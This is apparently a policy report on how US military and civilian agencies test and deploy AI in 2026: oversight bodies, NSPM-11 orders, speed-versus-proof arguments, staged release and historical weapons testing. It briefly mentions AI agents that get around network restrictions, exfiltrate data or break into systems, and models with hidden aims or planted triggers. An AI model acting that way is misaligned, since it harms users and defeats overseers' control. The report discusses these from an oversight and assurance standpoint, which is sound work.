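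DOT&E would probably never have examined most of the chatbots on GenAI.mil, even without the cuts. A larger office would matter more for a system like Maven, which affects decisions about the use of force and may become a formal programme.

DOT&E has also made its findings harder to find. *Pentagon scraps public weapons testing reports amid oversight concerns* (Terrill, 2026) describes how DOT&E removed its public reports from its website in August 2026. The Pentagon said this was to protect operational security. According to POGO, a watchdog group, the files were still on the site on 17 August but no longer linked, and the law requires DOT&E to give Congress an unclassified annual report. Removing the links hid the reports from casual readers but not from foreign intelligence services, which could already have copied years of them, although an enemy could learn something from a list of a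 weapon's faults.

### Judges in the Commerce Department and the NSA

The Commerce Department's testing center, formerly CAISI, is now the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), and it has good access to models. The Decoder's *US government now has pre-release access to AI models* reports that Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI have joined Anthropic and OpenAI in letting it test models before release. Developers also supply versions with weaker safeguards, so testers can see what a model can do when it does not refuse. The center had already completed more than 40 evaluations, and the new agreements allow tests in classified settings.

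All of this is voluntary, and the center mostly tests whether a model could help someone attack a computer network or make a biological or chemical weapon. A model could pass every such test and still misread a target record. NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* lists working with the Pentagon and the intelligence agencies on evaluation methods as one of the center's duties, but gives it no authority over what they deploy.

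Its freedom to publish is also in doubt. In June 2026 Senator Ted Budd wrote to two White House officials about reports that the center had been told to stop publishing its findings on frontier models. He asked them to let it publish as much as possible, noting that outside researchers use those findings (Office of Senator Budd, 2026). The center is still making some of its work public, since NIST lists later work on two Chinese models and a joint project with Britain's AI Security Institute.

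In July 2026 NIST opened another evaluation platform, AI Technology Evaluation (AITE), run by a different division. Developers can volunteer their models for tests on data that NIST keeps sealed, so the models cannot have seen the questions in training. An intelligence agency could copy that design for its own secret archives. For now, *AI Technology Evaluation (AITE)* lists only three tasks, all of them image analysis, for quantum science, genomics and public safety.

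The National Security Agency (NSA) has the most authority. In an executive order of 2 June 2026, separate from NSPM-11, Trump directed the NSA and other agencies to build a classified benchmark of how well AI models can hack. The NSA's director decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models". Developers can then choose whether to give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing a model to other trusted partners. They cannot refuse the assessment, and the NSA need not tell them the result, according to Breaking Defense (2026).

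The NSA's deputy director, Tim Kosiba, said in August that the agency wanted access to "all the models". Defense One's *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says* (2026) notes that his remarks did not make clear whether companies had begun to supply unreleased models. The programme excludes open-weight models. Outsiders cannot easily learn the other details, because the White House decided to share the framework only with participating companies, according to Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026).

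Keeping a hacking benchmark secret is reasonable, since publishing it would show attackers which models to use. Giving the NSA so many roles is harder to defend. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that the NSA's director both sets the standard and decides which models meet it, and that no outside expert is in a position to catch a mistake. The NSA is also a customer for the same models, and under NSPM-11 it helps write the test methods for other national security agencies.

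The federation proposes using federally funded research centers, such as MITRE and MIT's Lincoln Laboratory, as outside assessors. They have cleared staff and secure buildings, and they depend on the government rather than on money from AI developers. The Institute for Defense Analyses runs one of the proposed centers, and a separate center of the institute supports DOT&E. When work stopped on a support contract during the reorganisation, DOT&E had trouble accessing test data for about two months. An assessor would be in a stronger position with a multi-year contract that the assessed office could not cancel.

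### Britain's institute, developers and private evaluators

Britain's AI Security Institute, part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, also tests frontier models before release under voluntary agreements. Its researchers have published templates for AI safety cases, including one that argues a model lacks the ability to carry out serious cyberattacks. Such an argument is easier to support than one that a model will behave well, but it stops holding as models improve. The institute cannot block a release and does not decide what the Ministry of Defence may field.

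Developers know the most about their own models and have the most to lose from a bad result. Their reports are still useful because they contain evidence nobody else could collect, including some that is unflattering. An agency should treat these reports as the vendor's side of the argument and ask what an opponent would say. A second reader can help with this. For example, METR reviewed Anthropic's risk report and agreed with its conclusion but found the argument inadequate.

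Private evaluators such as METR and Apollo Research have the technical skill to do this. But the developer usually decides how much they see, how long they have and what they may publish, and an evaluator who is too harsh might not get access to the next model. These evaluators also cannot see how a military unit uses a model on a classified network. For the target-nomination tool, they could help with the first and fourth claims in the table, but someone with a clearance would have to judge the reviewers, the database and the drills. No single body in the public record has good access to both the model and its use, so an agency that wants a complete judgement probably has to assemble a team from several organisations.

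### What has come of NSPM-11's testing orders

Trump's memorandum of June 2026 was supposed to give these judges common methods. By early December, three of its main products were still not public.

| Order | Deadline | What the public can see |
|---|---|---|
| Standard methods for test, evaluation, verification and validation | 3 October 2026 | No published methods |
| Joint strategy for AI risk management and assurance, with baseline security practices | 3 October 2026 | No published strategy |
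| Roadmap for computing, including a test range for national security AI | 3 September 2026 | No published roadmap and no sign of a range |

Officials may still have met the deadlines. The White House required them to submit the methods for review before publishing them, and to publish only "where appropriate" and at suitable levels of classification, so finished methods may be circulating in secret. The strategy also needed review, and the deadline for the test range applied only to a plan for it.

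The closest thing to a public product came on 20 October, when the NSA, CAISSI and other agencies issued ten practices for handling incidents in which an AI agent does something significant that its user did not intend, especially during testing. Examples in the announcement (NSA, 2026) include agents that get around network restrictions, move sensitive data or break into other systems. Agencies can use the advice now, but it covers how to respond to such incidents, not how to test whether a system is fit for a mission. The announcement does not present the practices as a response to NSPM-11.

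According to the Institute for Law & AI, Congress separately ordered the Pentagon, in the defence authorization act for fiscal 2026, to develop a standard framework for assessing the AI models it uses. Until that framework or the White House's methods reach the offices that buy and field AI, an official signing off on a new model must either decide alone how much evidence is enough or use the standard of the last office to sign off on one.

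## How fast deployment can responsibly go: the arguments premise by premise

How much evidence an official should ask for before deploying an AI system depends partly on how much harm the delay would do. The Pentagon's leaders think delay is harmful enough to justify fielding a new model within weeks. Their critics think nobody should rely on a system for life-and-death decisions until someone has shown that it is safe enough. Both arguments rest on several premises, some of which are true of only some kinds of system.

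### The argument for speed

In the Department of War's January strategy, Hegseth wrote that military AI will be a race "for the foreseeable future, and therefore speed wins". He wanted projects in which failure speeds up learning, and updates that arrive faster than an enemy can adapt. Spelled out, the argument runs:

1. Military AI is a race, and the side that fields and updates its systems faster will win.
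2. Delay costs lives and advantage.
3. Use reveals faults faster than tests do.
4. Engineers can repair the faults that use reveals.
5. Therefore "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment".

Emilio Iasiello, a former intelligence analyst, makes the strongest version of the race argument. In OODA Loop's *The AI National Security Memorandum Strengthens U.S. Competitive Edge*, he argues that delays of months can turn into strategic disadvantages of years, because China has invested heavily in AI and steals what it cannot develop. But if the United States tested every model for three months and China tested none, testing would set American forces back three months this year and still only three months in ten years. The gap would widen only if the delay had compounding effects, for instance if units that get a tool late are also late in learning how to fight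 with it.

Two former Pentagon officials, Plumb and Horowitz (2025), argue in *Is the Pentagon Slowing Artificial Intelligence Adoption?* that adoption matters more than having the newest model and will decide whether the American or the Chinese military wins. If they are right, a force that uses last quarter's model well will beat one that has barely started using this month's, and a 30-day target for new releases addresses the less important part of the race.

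Outsiders also have little evidence of how fast China's forces are fielding AI. A state can test-fire a missile for others to see, but Khlaaf and Myers West (2025), in *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security*, point out that it is hard to confirm what software can do, and that past claims about AI have hidden how much of the work people were doing. For commercial models, Anthropic's chief executive estimates that American companies are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones (quoted in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*, StanislavKrym, 2026). A month of testing would use up about a sixth of a six-month lead if Chinese forces fielded their own models on the day of release, and less if they took longer.

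The war in Ukraine provides the best evidence that delay is harmful. According to Daniel Patt of the Hudson Institute, a think tank, GPS-guided Excalibur shells had a success rate of about 70% when Ukraine first used them and about 6% six weeks later, after Russian forces had adapted their jamming. An office that needed a year to approve a fix would have supplied a nearly useless shell for most of that year. An AI detector could become ineffective just as quickly once an enemy learned how to fool it.

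The evidence from Maven is less clear. *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System* (Kane and Chaudhry, 2026) reports that the tempo of the Iran campaign was more than double that of the opening of the 2003 invasion of Iraq, and that Project Maven says it has since accelerated targeting to 5,000 targets in a day. Like the figures Stanley gave Congress, these measure only speed, and the paper says nobody knows how many of the targets were correct. That matters because delaying a tool does no harm if it is no better than the method it replaces.

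Skipping steps doesn't always save time, either. GAO's *Weapon Systems Annual Assessment* (2026) found that some weapons programmes entered a fast-track route with technologies that still needed development, which delayed equipment the forces needed.

Using a system reveals its faults quickly when people can see and record them. Ukrainian drone units report problems directly to manufacturers, some of which revise their designs within weeks. The units also upload videos of their strikes to earn points they can exchange for equipment, which gives the government a record of what worked. Other faults are harder to notice than a lost drone signal, which a pilot recognizes at once. For example, an analyst usually doesn't notice when a summary leaves out a name.

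Suppose a chatbot answers a million requests a day and makes a serious error in one of every 10,000. It makes 100 such errors a day, whereas a test on 30,000 requests would find about three. But if users notice only one error in 100 and report one in ten of those, the department learns of only one of the 1,000 errors the chatbot makes every ten days.

Some systems are also easier to repair than others. If an enemy jams a drone's radio frequency, engineers can change the frequency. Retraining a language model may fix one fault but introduce another. No repair can undo a strike on a school or recover a secret file that an agent sent to the wrong address.

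The argument for speed therefore holds for tools whose failures are obvious, recorded and easy to fix. Hegseth applied its conclusion to the whole department, which also has tools that don't meet these conditions.

### The argument for proof first

Khlaaf and Myers West work at the AI Now Institute, a research organisation critical of the AI industry. Their case amounts to this:

1. A society should decide in advance how much risk it will accept from a dangerous technology.
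2. Before anyone relies on a system, its developers and owners should show that it stays within that limit in its particular use.
3. Nobody has set such limits for military AI, and general benchmarks cannot show whether a system would meet them.
4. Therefore armed forces should not use general-purpose models for targeting and similar work until they have both the limits and the evidence.

They draw on the work of Chauncey Starr, an engineer who helped develop the Hiroshima bomb and later pioneered the analysis of technological risk. For nuclear power, Starr proposed an upper limit of about one death a year for every 10,000 people, roughly the level of risk people accept in everyday life. He thought technical experts should measure risks and democratic institutions should decide which ones to accept.

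Starr did this work during an arms race with the Soviet Union. Khlaaf and Myers West argue that if engineers could set limits then, a race with China is no reason to abandon them now. They think talk of a race weakens established limits without anyone openly choosing new ones, because officials trying to keep up come to accept whatever risk the current models carry. Hegseth's instruction to weigh risks as if the country were at war fits this description, since it calls for tolerating more risk without specifying how much. Khlaaf and Myers West add that hastily adopted models introduce weaknesses that enemies can exploit, so fear of falling behind could itself put the United States at a disadvantage.

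Engineers already express such limits as safety integrity levels. Each level sets how often a safety function may fail when it is needed, from at most one time in ten at level 1 to at most one in 10,000 at level 4. By the rule of three, supporting a claim of level 1 takes about 30 trials without a failure, and supporting a claim of level 4 takes about 30,000. A limit can therefore speed up testing, because testers know when they have done enough.

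The Cold War record is less reassuring than Khlaaf and Myers West suggest. Starr's limit applied to civilian power stations, and the armed forces took much larger risks with nuclear weapons. In 1961 an American bomber broke up over North Carolina and dropped two hydrogen bombs, one of which went through most of the steps needed to detonate.

A demand for proof also has no natural end, because no test is complete and a critic can always ask for another dialect, another kind of weather or another enemy trick. Meanwhile, people keep using the existing method, which has errors of its own. Suppose analysts miss one in 100 warnings of an attack, a new tool misses one in 500, and 1,000 warnings arrive each month. Each extra month of testing would then mean eight more missed warnings than deploying the tool.

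Khlaaf and Myers West reject human performance as the standard for AI, because AI systems fail in different and less predictable ways. They are right that analysts and an AI system with equal error rates can pose different dangers, since copies of one model tend to fail together. But a commander who never compares the tool with the analysts cannot know what is lost by waiting. Kane and Chaudhry, who also want independent testing, support the comparison. They say that a model "has no business in a targeting cell" if it has never demonstrated its accuracy against that of analysts.

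### Letting the pace follow the stakes

Plumb and Horowitz call the choice between faster adoption and responsible use a false dichotomy. Their example is Combined Joint All-Domain Command and Control, a programme to modernise military command centres, in which technical experts worked directly with the people who would use the software. The software had a minimum working version after 18 months and was in use worldwide six months later. Plumb used to head the CDAO, which led the work. She and Horowitz give no error rates. Two years is quick for the Pentagon but many times longer than 30 days.

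A middle position is to set the pace of each deployment by how much harm a mistake could do, whether anyone could undo it, and how soon someone would notice. An agency would then release a system in stages.

| Stage | Who relies on the output | What the agency can learn | What it will probably miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shadow running | Nobody, because staff continue to work as before | How the tool compares with staff on real work | How staff would behave if they relied on it |
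| Limited release | One unit, on tasks it can redo | Whether staff catch the tool's errors | Rare faults, and faults that appear only elsewhere |
| Wider release | More units, once results meet limits set beforehand | How common the rarer faults are | Faults that nobody records |

In the first stage, a summariser could process every message for two weeks while analysts kept reading the originals. Experts would check only cases where the summary and the analyst's notes disagreed. This would take computing time and expert hours, but errors in the summaries could not mislead anyone, because nobody would act on them.

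The results should determine when each stage ends. *Coordinated Pausing* (2023) similarly proposed that AI developers pause certain research whenever a model fails a set of safety evaluations and resume only after meeting certain safety thresholds. Small Wars Journal notes that Trump's June memorandum, NSPM-11, assumes that speed and safety can be parallel processes rather than successive gates. Working in parallel is fine during shadow running, but once people act on the output, testers may find a fault only after it has done harm.

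Releasing in stages has its own weaknesses. A task can become more dangerous without anyone deciding it should, as when a summary written for a routine briefing ends up in a target file. Staff who like a trial version may resist giving it up. An enemy who finds a fault during the early stages can wait until the wider release to exploit it.

An agency could make time for these stages by speeding up its security approvals, which would usually save more time than skipping tests. According to Kane and Chaudhry, a single authorization to operate (ATO) can take 12 to 18 months, and no Pentagon decision-maker surveyed in mid-2026 reported less than six. By comparison, the government's assessment of the Chinese model GLM-5.2 took about a month. Kane and Chaudhry propose provisional security approvals with continuous monitoring for models that change often, while keeping a separate check on whether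 the model does its job.

### Does assurance speed up adoption?

Kane and Chaudhry also claim that good testing would speed up adoption, because operators bypass tools they distrust and commanders field only what has passed a test they trust. If so, speed and caution would conflict much less. They offer no measurements, but some examples support the claim. Engineers designed the F-16's ground-collision system to avoid needless pull-ups, because pilots would have switched off a system that interfered with ordinary low flying. In the Second World War, some American submarine crews disobeyed orders and disabled part of their torpedoes' detonating mechanism after it had failed too often.

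GenAI.mil is a counterexample because its use spread quickly even though Hegseth's strategy set no measure of how often its models fail. People seem to adopt convenient office tools without asking for test results. The experiments on automation bias suggest they may then trust these tools too much, which is a different problem from bypassing them.

The claim is probably true of equipment whose failures are obvious and put the user in danger, and false of tools whose errors go unnoticed. The Pentagon could check by giving half its units the test results for a new tool and comparing how the two groups used it three months later. It should count how often people relied on the tool when it was wrong, as well as how often they used it. Some tests will rightly slow adoption by showing that a tool is bad.

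### A rule for when to stop testing

An agency with a partly tested system can decide one week at a time. It should keep testing as long as the expected harm that another week of testing would avert exceeds the expected cost of that week's delay:

chance of finding a serious fault × weekly harm from the fault × weeks until users would find and correct it > benefit lost in a week.

The numbers below are invented. The summariser condenses policy documents for an office, and the table measures its benefits and harms in staff hours. For the targeting aid, the unit is lives, counting soldiers and civilians equally.

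| | Document summariser | Targeting aid |
|---|---|---|
| Benefit lost by a week's delay | 500 hours | 2 lives |
| Chance that another week of testing finds a serious fault | 10% | 10% |
| Harm the fault would do each week in use | 200 hours | 5 lives |
| Time until users would find and correct it | 4 weeks | 8 weeks |
| Expected harm averted by testing | 0.10 × 200 × 4 = 80 hours | 0.10 × 5 × 8 = 4 lives |
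| Decision | Field it now | Test for another week |

The rule can also favour delaying the summariser or fielding the targeting aid. If the summariser's first week of testing had a 70% chance of finding a serious fault, it would have averted an expected 560 hours of harm, more than the 500 hours lost to delay, so the delay would have been justified. Suppose testers have already found the targeting aid's common faults, and the chance of finding another falls to 4%. A further week of testing would save an expected 1.6 lives, fewer than the two lost to delay, so the unit should field the aid. If a war had begun and the aid would save ten lives a week, the unit should field it even if the chance of finding another fault were 10%.

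An agency can also justify deploying sooner by getting better at noticing faults. If users of the targeting aid would find and correct the fault in one week instead of eight, another week of testing would avert an expected loss of only half a life, and the unit could field the aid now. Faster detection doesn't help with a fault that does all its damage on the first day.

Releasing the aid to one unit in ten cuts both the weekly harm and the weekly benefit by nine-tenths, so the rule's result for that unit does not change. The case for a limited release is that one unit may discover a fault that would otherwise have reached all ten.

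This calculation assumes that the agency can estimate the numbers. Suppose it has seen none of the vendor's test results and keeps poor logs. The chance of finding a serious fault might be anywhere from 1% to 30%, and users might take between one and 50 weeks to correct it. Even if the agency knows that the fault would cause five deaths a week, testing could avert an expected 0.05 to 75 deaths. If nobody has compared the tool with the present method, the harm from delay is also unknown, and could be ten deaths a week or none. An official could justify either testing first or deploying now by choosing suitable assumptions. Shadow running would help with both estimates, because it shows how much better the tool is than current practice and what kinds of fault it has.

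The rule has other limits. It covers only the next week, so it could end a test that would have found many problems in its third week but none in its first. Someone must also decide how many hours or lives a military advantage is worth, a judgment Starr would have left to political institutions rather than testers. The laws of war also require commanders to take feasible precautions to spare civilians, regardless of the rule's result.

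### Torpedoes and a bunker bomb

The Mark 14 torpedo, the standard weapon of American submarines in the Second World War, shows that testing can be inadequate even without a rush. The Navy began designing it in 1931, ten years before the United States entered the war. But each torpedo cost about $10,000, and the Navy never test-fired a production model with a live warhead.

The torpedo had several serious faults. It ran about ten feet deeper than its setting. The magnetic device meant to set it off beneath a ship's keel often triggered too early, and the device for direct hits often failed when the torpedo struck squarely. Depth tests had missed the depth error partly because the practice warheads were lighter than real ones. The sensor in the depth recorder was also in the same bad position as the torpedo's own, so both gave the same wrong reading. A language model that grades a similar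 model could miss errors in the same way, because the two may share them.

Submarine commanders complained from the first month of the war, but the Bureau of Ordnance, which was responsible for torpedoes, was slow to accept that the torpedo was at fault. In June 1942, after crews had fired about 800 torpedoes in combat, Rear Admiral Charles Lockwood had his submariners fire at a fishing net. Three shots in two days showed that the torpedo ran too deep. Correcting the depth exposed a fault in the magnetic device, and switching that device off exposed a third fault. The Navy took almost two years of war to fix all three.

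Advocates of speed can fairly say that combat exposed what a decade of peacetime work had missed. But combat showed only that something was wrong, and the submariners needed controlled testing to find the cause. The tests that identified it were small and cheap, and could have been run before the war.

The GBU-28 bomb is a better argument for speed. In early 1991 American commanders wanted to hit Iraqi command bunkers too deep for their existing bombs, and engineers built a new one from old howitzer barrels within weeks. On 24 February they dropped one in the Nevada desert, where it went more than 100 feet into the ground. Two days later a rocket sled drove another through 22 feet of reinforced concrete. Aircraft dropped two over Iraq soon afterwards, and one hit its bunker. The engineers had a single clear requirement and a test that took seconds, and the commanders had no other weapon that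 would work. Under those conditions two tests were enough to justify using the bomb, although they could not show that it was reliable.

The Navy's electric Mark 18 torpedo also succeeded. Westinghouse took on the work in 1942, and submarines were using the torpedo by late 1943. It left no trail of bubbles for the enemy to follow, and it sank many ships. But in October 1944, one fired by the USS Tang circled back and sank the submarine, killing 78 of the crew. Such failures were rare enough that a few more weeks of testing might not have produced one. The Navy could still make a reasonable case for fielding the torpedo when it did.

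### The July 2026 demonstrations

Hegseth's strategy gave its seven leading projects until 9 July 2026 for a first demonstration by users. Edwards (2026), in *Pentagon Launches 'Agent Network' to Advance AI-Enabled Battle Management*, reported the public launch of one of them, Agent Network, in late June. Another, GenAI.mil, was already in wide use. Kane and Chaudhry were therefore too sweeping when they wrote in August that the department had missed the deadline and had made no statements about the projects' status. Some demonstrations may also have taken place in secret. However, Agent Network's launch does not show that commanders can use its agents well.

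If Kane and Chaudhry are right about the other projects, waiving rules was not enough to finish them. They blame shortages, including a shortage of engineers that the Barrier Removal Board cannot fix by waiving rules. An engineer may wait most of a year for a security clearance, and accrediting a Pentagon computing facility takes 6 to 18 months, or more than two years if it is classified or complex. Contracts often do not give the department the right to train AI on data from its own operations. Congress had also authorised a testing sandbox, an evaluation team and a subcommittee to assign responsibility for AI oversight. By August all three deadlines had passed, and the department had set up none of them.

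Chaudhry works for the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for tighter control of AI. An advocate of faster deployment could reply that the board had not yet reached the rules that mattered, and the missed deadline fits both explanations. But an office that lacks the people to field a system probably also lacks the people to monitor it, which makes a hurried release riskier.

### Anthropic's delay

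In September 2026, Amodei argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that developers should slow the growth of AI's capabilities so that work on preventing risks can keep up. Two months later, his company acted on this argument. Rojas (2026) reports in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* that Anthropic delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks to improve its alignment and the security of its weights, and moved more than 100 technical staff to safety work. No particular incident prompted the delay.

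In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei calls a halt to AI development infeasible and undesirable, partly because he thinks authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first. He therefore accepts that there is a race but denies that this determines how fast to go. He also called six weeks a very substantial delay, given how close the American companies are to one another.

His decision is some evidence against the claim that a competitor cannot risk waiting, although Anthropic does not yet know how much the delay will hurt it. It is weaker evidence about the Pentagon's 30-day target, because the company delayed training a future model and kept selling its current ones.

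After training each model that advances the frontier, Anthropic will also wait 14 days before using it in research to make future models more capable. The aim is to limit recursive self-improvement, in which AI models help to build better ones at an increasing pace. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, cites Reuters as reporting that Amodei wants the law to require a wait of 60 to 90 days. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, finds 14 days hopelessly inadequate. He had compared Amodei's first essay to a proposal to drive at 50 km/h instead of 90 through thick fog near the Grand Canyon. After reading the second essay, he thought he should have said 85 km/h instead of 50, which would be a much smaller slowdown.

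Anthropic's two-week wait is long enough to find common faults but probably too short to find a hidden aim or a planted trigger. It will be most useful if Anthropic spends it testing and extends it when the results are bad. A defence agency could benefit if other developers did the same. The wait starts when training ends, while the Pentagon's 30-day deadline starts at public release, so an agency could ask for the test results before its own deadline starts.
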